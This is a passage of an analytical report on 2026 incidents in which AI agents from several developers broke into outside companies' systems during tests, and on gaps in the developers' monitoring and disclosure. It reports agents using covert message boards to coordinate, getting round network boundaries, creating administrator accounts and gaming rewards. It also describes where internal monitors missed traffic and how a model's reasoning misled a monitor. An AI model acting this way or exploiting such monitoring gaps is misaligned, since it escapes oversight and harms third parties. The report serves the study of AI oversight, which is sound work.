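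Agents that needed software had to use the package service, which made it close to a required gateway. It could show that something had passed through, but not reliably whose it was. In May, the board's first users were agents in training runs, while the activity that responders traced in June came from a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents from unrelated projects were using the same board, but someone who saw only one of these cases could easily have thought it was peculiar to that project.

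Shared credentials made tracing harder, but responders still connected the June alert to ExploitGym. OpenAI had recognized the general problem in advance and listed "insufficient attribution" among the risks its network controls were supposed to address. On July 5 and 6, it removed the shared credential from new research workloads.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of its data.

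The July 19 alert concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure and at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the breach. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this his favorite detail.

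OpenAI therefore discovered the Hugging Face breach because of something else its agents did six days after the breach ended. It might soon have found out anyway from the victim, since Hugging Face's investigators had come across the address of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI acted quickly once responders understood the July 19 alert. Responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs, blocked the evaluation from starting again and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then began shutting down the whole family of models involved, and by July 23 staff had reported that all of the family's workloads were shut down. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of models derived from it. On July 29 it found one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, that was still getting a little traffic.

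That last checkpoint shows how hard the first link is. OpenAI was searching for one named family of models, with teams from across the company involved and executives receiving regular reports, yet it found the last one six days after the search had apparently ended. A routine quarterly update of a register would probably do worse.

### The changes to monitoring and decision-making

OpenAI's plan addresses most of the points where the chain had failed. The company is setting up common baseline monitoring across its research environments, covering logins, network traffic and the systems that manage its machines. It has also extended chain-of-thought monitoring, which had concentrated on coding agents, to research workloads.

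The monitoring requirement depends on the class of model. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest released model at the time of the incident, it applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the model can use tools. For the more capable Astra class, it also applies to ordinary use with tools. OpenAI eventually aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. Until then, somebody has to classify each model, including models still in training and improving from week to week. The model behind the breach was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it might have been a borderline case.

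OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false. It is also working on a system that would end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

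Under the new rule, the June 27 evaluation would have continued only if the responders could show that the alert was mistaken. It continued that day because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. Paging three kinds of team together should also make an alignment problem harder to overlook when there is a security problem too.

The rule could still fail in the way the June response did. A tired responder might assume that strange network activity is a normal part of a hacking test and dismiss the alert as a false positive. To prevent this, OpenAI is developing severity-based triggers, a list of behaviors that staff must escalate whatever they think the explanation is. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which the internal team saw in May.

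Finally, OpenAI plans to specify which teams must join a response and who has the authority to pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Approval of restarts matters because the agents regained internet access within about a day of the July 7 restart. Much of this was still unfinished in August. Under the words "Changes made", OpenAI described what its escalation protocol "will" do and did not name the people who would hold the new authority.

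### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI said that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face. On that account, the page would have come by about July 10, nine days before the alert that exposed the breach.

The claim is believable, within limits. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have had plenty to find. A test on old transcripts can show that the necessary information was there and that a machine could pick it out. This means that OpenAI had the records but had not read them.

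But during its investigation, OpenAI used what it learned to improve its monitors' recall (the share of real cases they flag) for the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. If the system it tested included those improvements, a good result on the same incident was almost guaranteed. A more informative test would use an incident that the monitor's builders had never seen.

The claim also doesn't include a false alarm rate. METR reported that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, a week with 30,000 such runs would produce 300 false alarms, and spending half an hour on each would take 150 hours of staff time. Responders would learn to clear alerts quickly, and the 30-minute rule would become much less effective.

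Even a correct page would only have given people the chance to act. On June 27, they investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. Future models may also be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, noted that OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra showed a substantial decline in how much its chain of thought reveals about possible misbehavior.

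### The dispute over hindsight

Reporters and bloggers disagreed with OpenAI more about how to judge the facts than about the facts themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI replied that the signs are clear only in retrospect. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published on the same day it wrote that they "should have".

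Some of the disagreement comes from treating OpenAI as if everyone there knew the same things. In early August, WIRED covered a talk by OpenAI employees under the headline *OpenAI didn’t notice its AI agents using a message board* (2026). Around the same time, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms" during the July 5 response. Three weeks later, after the technical report had disclosed the May sighting, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* stated that the company "knew in late May". All three accounts can be true, depending on whether "OpenAI" means the research team, the responders on call in June or Stuckey.

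The magazine that published the early August story later asked why employees who knew about the board had apparently not told Stuckey and other security leaders. A spokesperson repeated the point about hindsight and mentioned continuing work on coordination but did not answer the question.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report left out the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. This is the most important gap, because the remedy depends on that reasoning. If the on-call staff thought the activity was part of the test, they need better triggers. If they were worried but lacked the authority to interrupt an expensive experiment, they need that authority. If they expected trouble for interrupting it, neither change would help much unless they were also more independent of the research teams.

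The hindsight defense is partly right. Nobody in May could have been expected to predict that a few odd notes would end in an attack on another company. But staff didn't need hindsight to see that agents were using the internet without permission, because the rule against it already existed. How careless it was to let this pass depends partly on how many similar observations OpenAI's staff made in those months that came to nothing. Ignoring one of five such warnings would look careless, but if there were 5,000, the problem was mainly sorting them.

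METR's investigators could not settle any of this. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices, and their agreement with the company excluded its investigation process, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. They took no payment and stood by their conclusions, but they acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgment calls. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Vaughan made much the same point about the regulators who depended on NASA.

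State officials have more power to obtain answers. Axios reported that in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. If records of the June 27 decision exist, they may be most likely to become public through an official investigation.

### Later discoveries

In September, Reuters reported another case, which OpenAI then confirmed. According to Nolan, agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for roughly two months. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The editing stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down.

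If those visits came before July 5, yet another group inside OpenAI knew that agents were using unauthorized message boards while the leaders of the security response did not.

Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers pressured anyone and did not disclose when it learned of the activity. It argued that the case resembled others it had already made public and that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. If the employees' account is accurate, ordinary structural secrecy cannot explain the silence, because people who knew were pressured not to speak. But the employees described pressure to keep the matter from the public, not from safety staff.

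OpenAI has also been searching its older records month by month, working backward from the Hugging Face breach. By September 25 it had notified dozens of outside organizations about possible effects of its agents' behavior, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It had found 53 cases in which agents posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. These totals will probably rise as the company reviews earlier months. But they depend on what it recorded at the time, so a month with no discoveries could mean that nothing happened or that the logs were poor.

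## Other incidents at AI developers compared

After OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. It found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. Anthropic described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Until the search, the company had not known that the models in those evaluations could reach the internet.

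### Anthropic's search of its own records

On July 23, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 past runs in which it thought Claude could have got online. By the next day, it had identified all three intrusions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that one of the models responsible was an internal-only research model. The oldest transcripts had been on file for about three months.

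Each time, Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the practice environments. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that neither had known about the open connection.

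Anthropic knew what its prompts said and Irregular supplied the machines, so comparing the prompts with the machines before a test would have exposed the contradiction between them. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks of this kind could have revealed the problem sooner. The level crossing at Hixon failed in much the same way.

Outsiders were also unlikely to alert Anthropic. In the most damaging case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. By July 30, Anthropic had contacted two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Without its own search, Anthropic might never have learned of these cases. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its own breach within days, which gave OpenAI a second chance to find out.

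Anthropic's search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, it had used AI agents to find the relevant ones, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which included the break-in, in August while gathering transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic reported the break-in in September.

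Anthropic could have read all 141,006 runs perfectly and still missed the January case, because that set was incomplete. Preparing a complete set of files for METR, the outside reviewer, made the company check what it had left out, so it found the mistake before METR had read anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. These included training runs, evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is fairly reassuring, though the people who designed the scan already knew what the four cases looked like.

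*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported further cases. A model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Another Anthropic model had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. The State Department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic may well have considered these cases less severe than a break-in, so they don't contradict its September statement. But Anthropic discovered them only in late September. The company was already rebuilding its monitoring in August, yet it took at least three weeks to find that month's applications.

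### Why nobody had read the transcripts

In April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on August 31, acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

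Anthropic's July report suggests that a practice range full of invented companies can go unmonitored because it looks low-risk when nothing in it is real. OpenAI's monitoring had also left out the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. Since both companies overlooked the same area, a shared belief about where danger lies seems a better explanation than carelessness at either one. Turner found similar shared beliefs before each of the disasters he studied.

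Sampling often misses rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs contained an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. If reviewers examine a random fraction *f* of the runs, their chance of picking at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶. That is about 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. Anthropic did not give its sampling rate.

Reviewers would have had much better odds looking for the open connection than for an attack. If 1,000 of the runs had touched the internet harmlessly, a 1% sample would almost certainly have included at least one.

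Anthropic had a related problem with reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models. By the spring of 2026 it was producing them faster than its systems could vet them. An automated review flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and the flags piled up. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Every repaired environment also had to pass a new review before another training run could use it.

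Even so, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Something similar happened with OpenAI's alert of June 27. More monitoring would not have helped either company at this step.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects its reviewers to work more closely with the environments' owners. Closer contact with owners could improve or weaken the reviews, because an owner often knows why an environment behaves oddly but also wants it back in training. Wilensky's factory accountants were in a similar position to these reviewers, but people outside the factory decided their promotions.

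Two of Anthropic's other changes depend less on anyone's judgment. A new classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious) monitors high-risk tests as they run. If a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company is also building controls into the internal systems that run its models, so employees cannot accidentally start agents with weaker safeguards. If every internal agent has to use those systems, the controls would apply even to projects the safety teams don't know about.

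Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow practices that include checking the network before every evaluation and monitoring it continuously. These practices are harder to enforce because the tester's own staff have to do the checking.

### One vendor and four developers

Anthropic told Irregular about the open connection on July 27. Irregular informed the other affected developers within days, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Meta and Google had all used Irregular, and their models had also broken into real systems during its tests. The open connection was separate from the fault behind the Hugging Face breach.

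A vendor that works for several developers is well placed to notice a pattern that none of them can see alone. Irregular did not notice this one, which the separation between firms had hidden. After Anthropic told it about the problem, Irregular passed the warning to three of Anthropic's competitors, which might otherwise have kept testing in the same way.

The public heard about it much more slowly. The Information first reported Meta's case on August 5, in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Citing people familiar with the matter, the story reported that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The radio reporter Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very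 brief and vague".

Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter asking, among other things, when and how Meta had first detected the activity, whether staff had monitored the tests in real time, and who at the company could approve running a model with reduced safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Meta's statement did not answer these questions, and an outsider would need the answers to work out where Meta's oversight had failed.

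Google did not disclose until September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. It had learned of the break-ins at the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Its reasons were that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognized a real company. Google confirmed the cases only after The Wall Street Journal contacted it, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*.

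Constantin argued that one misconfigured test environment would point to a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four developers losing control of four models would show something about what the models can do. Constantin is right about how the models got online, and the four cases should count as one for that purpose. They should count as more than one as evidence about visibility, because Anthropic had the transcripts but had not read them closely, and there is no public sign that the other three companies noticed anything before Irregular told them.

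Another limit of a developer's authority is that its order to stop testing a model doesn't cover tests run by other organizations, which may continue unless someone warns them. From July 25 to 28, agents in cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. Most of these instances involved Claude Mythos 5, one of the models behind the intrusions that Anthropic had identified on July 24. Anthropic had already stopped its own cybersecurity evaluations, but the institute was running its tests separately and had deliberately given the agents internet access.

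### Older cases: Grok, Bing and ChatGPT

In three earlier cases, people bypassed an approval or did not tell those who might have objected. The accounts of two of these cases come mainly from former insiders who had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders, so they are less certain than the cases above.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated topics. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question, at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

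This was the second such episode in three months. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed another unwelcome change to Grok's prompt on an employee who made it without asking anyone. xAI had a review process, but at the time it was only a policy, which employees were technically able to skip. Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok was answering them in public. The same change to a bot that only xAI's researchers used could have lasted much longer.

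In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without that approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that they had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

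OpenAI's own directors learned of the missing approval by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Keach Hagey recounts that an employee stopped one of the directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Nobody had mentioned the missing approval during the meeting, so the directors had not learned of it through the formal route.

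Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had not known in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. ChatGPT was a public release that OpenAI's safety staff presumably knew about, so only the board, which had the most authority to stop the launch, was uninformed. Managers may have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board, because OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and a closely related model was already available to developers. Altman has disputed Toner's recollection of events in general terms.

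### The cases side by side

In the table, the delay runs from the first sign of the problem until people who could act on it knew. Some delays are ranges because the companies gave only the month.

| Case | First sign | Who noticed | Delay | Link that broke | Structural feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents' message board, late May | An internal team | About 8 weeks | Passing the finding on | Team boundaries; escalation |
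| Anthropic, three intrusions, 2026 | Test transcripts, from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | 3 to 4 months | Reading the record | Boundary between firms |
| Anthropic, fourth intrusion, 2026 | Test transcripts, January | Anthropic staff gathering files for METR | 6 to 8 months | Reading the record | Boundary between firms |
| Anthropic, visa forms, 2026 | First application, May | Anthropic, late September | 4 to 5 months | Probably reading the record | Unclear |
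| Meta and Google, 2026 | Intrusions in May | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | 2 to 3 months | Probably reading the record | Boundary between firms |
| xAI's Grok, 2025 | Strange replies, May 14 | Users of X | About a day at most | Knowing that the change existed | Gateway that staff could avoid |
| Bing in India, 2022 | Strange replies to users | Users, then an OpenAI employee | Unknown | Knowing that the test existed | Boundary between firms; skipped approval |
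| ChatGPT launch, 2022 | The launch itself | Directors reading Twitter | Until after the launch | Telling people who could stop it | Escalation |

Routine monitoring found hardly any of these problems. Anthropic acted after a competitor's announcement, and then again when an outside investigator needed files. Meta and Google apparently learned of their problems from a vendor, and xAI from the public. OpenAI is a partial exception because its monitoring did raise alerts.

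The delays fit Kwon and Casper's point about released products. The shortest known delay involved Grok, which was answering the public, while the problems in internal tests took two to eight months to surface. Grok's fault was also much easier to recognize, because people could notice a chatbot changing the subject to South Africa without any training. Some of the difference in delay therefore comes from the kind of problem rather than from who could see it.

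Four of the eight rows involve a boundary between firms, as Turner's and Vaughan's work would predict. This support is weaker than the count suggests, because three of the four rows trace back to one vendor's mistake. Companies also have a reason to give accounts that place part of the blame on others.

Compartmentalization's absence from the table is poor evidence that it is harmless. If only a dozen people know about a project, few can notice a problem and even fewer can tell a journalist about it. Independence is missing too, probably because outsiders can't see whether safety staff felt free to object, which is easier to learn through fieldwork.

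### What incident reports leave out

A table like this one can include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. Google did not disclose its cases for seven weeks and might never have done so. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many were not yet public, and most were not known to have caused harm. In some of the tests, staff had been trying to make the models misbehave.

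That number is hard to interpret without the total number of runs. Mills's sources put the companies' test runs in the hundreds of thousands or more. Thirty thousand incidents would be 10% of 300,000 runs, but only about 0.006% of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched.

Mills's report is relevant to judging how careless OpenAI's employees were in letting the May sighting pass. If problematic behavior was that common, they may have had thousands of odd incidents to sort through. But many of these incidents were discovered only in later investigations, so staff may have seen few of them at the time.

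A company that searches harder for incidents also looks worse in the table. Anthropic has three rows partly because it searched 481 million transcripts and published what it found. A developer with no rows may be more careful, or it may not have looked. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* pointed out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that Anthropic's experience shows how much it takes to find out. McGoey would expect some companies to respond by searching less.

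Companies also write the first accounts of their own incidents, and those accounts can change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. A reader of the July report would have focused on network settings, but the September assessment gives equal reason to worry about the monitors. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated too.

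OpenAI's row would also have changed. On August 10, The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had not noticed the message board for weeks. A table compiled that day would have listed a failure to read the record. After OpenAI disclosed the May sighting sixteen days later, the entry would have been a failure to pass the finding on.

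METR's investigation of Anthropic may produce a fuller account than its investigation of OpenAI, where it had less time and narrower access. The agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. If METR asks who knew what, it could add evidence for the table cells that now rely on Anthropic's own statements.

The largest gap in this comparison is problems that staff caught early, most of which are probably recorded only in internal messages. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had learned to game its rewards, and they discarded three days of training to undo it. The episode is public because Anthropic mentioned it six months later while explaining something that had gone wrong.

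Incident reports rarely give the number of projects that used a safeguard or the number that avoided it, and without those totals even a useful safeguard can look worthless. If 100 projects go through a required gateway and 5% of them cause an incident, while another 20 avoid the gateway and 20% of those do, the published record would show five incidents with the gateway and four without. Yet a project that went through the gateway was only a quarter as likely to cause an incident.

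## What AI developers state about their internal use, and what the law makes them report

Companies sometimes publish the share of their internal AI use that they monitor, though incident reports rarely give totals. In March 2026, OpenAI announced it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local setups, which the company was working to cover. It said serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

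The 99.9% in the March announcement was a share of coding traffic only, so it did not include the evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on coding agents rather than research workloads, which is consistent with the March announcement.

### How 99.9% can be less than half

Suppose a developer's models handle 1,000 units of internal traffic a month. A unit could be a billion tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. All the numbers in this table are invented except the 99.9%.

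| Internal use | Traffic | Share monitored | Traffic monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 400 | 99.9% | 399.6 |
| Office and data-analysis agents | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Research workloads and evaluations | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 300 | 0% | 0 |
| All internal use | 1,000 | 47% | 469.6 |

The company monitors almost all of its coding traffic but less than half of its total traffic. If research and reinforcement learning traffic doubled while everything else stayed the same, total traffic would rise to 1,500 units and monitored traffic to 489.6. Overall coverage would fall to about 33%, but the company could still truthfully report that it monitors 99.9% of its coding traffic.

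Monitoring the last 0.1% of coding traffic would raise the monitored share of all traffic by 0.04 percentage points, whereas monitoring half of the reinforcement learning traffic would raise it by 15 points. But the last 0.1% may deserve more attention than its size suggests, because unusual projects are probably overrepresented in it. Engineers tend to build their own setup when the standard tools don't allow something they want to do. The share of traffic monitored is also a poor guide to the number of deployments monitored, because one busy coding tool could produce more traffic than 500 small experiments.

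### An outside estimate of OpenAI's coverage

Last summer, OpenAI gave two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, access to its code, its internal documents and about a dozen staff for three weeks from July 21. Rein and Kaufman (2026) write in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that a main aim was to estimate what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored. They studied the system as it stood on and before July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

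The estimate was 99.2% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For agents running on the company's strongest models more generally, it was 75% to 94%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*. The monitoring system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began.

These are shares of the traffic that OpenAI intended to monitor. From May to July, a gap that OpenAI's staff had already noticed left roughly 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored, so monitors actually read closer to 89% of Codex traffic (0.992 × 0.90). The 10% is a rough estimate because OpenAI had not logged the data needed for a better one, and it covers a later period than the March announcement. OpenAI fixed the gap during the exercise.

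The 75% to 94% is also a share of only the traffic through one standard interface to the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). It excludes agents on a separate service that OpenAI's researchers use, and METR could not work out how large that service was. If nobody monitored that service, the overall share would be between 37.5% and 47% if it carried as much traffic as the standard interface, and between 68% and 85% if it carried a tenth as much.

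Coverage was highest for a standard product on a shared interface, lower for the other agents on that interface, and unknown for the service built for research. This pattern is consistent with required gateways largely determining what safety staff can see, but it doesn't prove it. OpenAI may have started with coding agents because so many employees used them.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes long reports on the risks from its models, including those it uses only internally. It planned to issue one every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on how the company reviews a model before internal deployment, how it monitors internal use, and the limits of that monitoring.

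The report revealed two internal-only models. One, "Model 2", is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had made available outside the company. Without the report, the public might not have known that Model 2 existed.

Anthropic also disclosed cases that its safeguards failed to cover. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them. Anthropic's report also disclosed that contractors exchanged 133 million messages with models while bioweapon filters were off for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters block dangerous answers and don't count deployments, but the mistake resembles OpenAI's because a safeguard that worked for most users left out a whole category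 of them.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The assessment covered events up to July 15, eight days before the company began the search that uncovered its models' break-ins. Mowshowitz cited the break-ins as a reason to doubt Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. On this view, the low rating is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff can see what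 its models are doing, and it will become less reassuring as the models improve.

The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated how much the company could see.

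The review was light, based on that document alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. On October 15, Anthropic later announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. Under that arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risk.

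### What the other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their rules for "broad internal deployment". It lists answers from OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai, though not every company answered every question. One developer said outside testers had finished all their safety tests before broad internal deployment, another said they had finished only some by then, and a third said the tests came afterwards.

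The answers about internal rules varied just as much. One developer had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities. It believed models with "Critical" abilities would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them, and said it had no such model. By August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have Critical abilities.

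Only one respondent chose the option of logging all internal inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days, and none chose the option of analyzing all internal interactions for abnormal activity. Some may have done part of this without choosing the option, and one said its safeguards depended on the product and the type of harm.

Because these answers cover only "broad" internal deployment, they can miss models that few employees use. Only a few OpenAI employees used the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a rule that takes effect at broad internal deployment might never have applied to it. Similarly, when Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research, but not to small ones.

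Google and Meta have disclosed more in private. Together with Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. A register that relies on employees to report their own projects would miss such a deployment, because no employee would know about it.

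METR let each company withdraw without explanation and redact its own information, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't use the report to find out whether Google or Meta monitors more than the others. They also can't tell whether xAI is missing because METR didn't ask it to take part, because it refused, or because it dropped out.

xAI's own leader has made the most striking public statement about its safety function. According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk said some months before the August report that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. If that was accurate, an xAI employee with a concern about an internal model had no specialist team to take it to.

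### Should outsiders assume that internal use is unmonitored?

Before OpenAI's March announcement, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. After reviewing public materials, he advised readers to assume that a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says otherwise. Companies were already using unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyze the results of safety tests, so he thought they should at least log all internal use, analyze the logs afterwards and follow up on anything worrying. He expected that they would soon need systems able to intervene in real time.

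OpenAI and Anthropic have now said that they monitor some of their internal use, and outsiders have checked a little of this. Adler's presumption still makes sense for whatever a company doesn't mention. A reader who applied it in March to everything except coding at OpenAI would have correctly guessed that monitoring of research was patchy. Companies do have security reasons to keep quiet about their monitoring, so one that says nothing may still monitor well. But outsiders can't tell when this is the case, and the discoveries of 2026 mostly revealed less monitoring than people had supposed.

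### Where the safety committees sit

Developers have also disclosed who reviews the risks of their models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees examines evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The framework applies to agents used only inside OpenAI if they substantially advance what AI can do, so someone first has to judge what counts as substantial.

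Anthropic has an executive, the responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety policy. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and appoint part of its board. The trust may ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should for the next one. Google DeepMind's framework assigns deployment decisions to corporate governance bodies.

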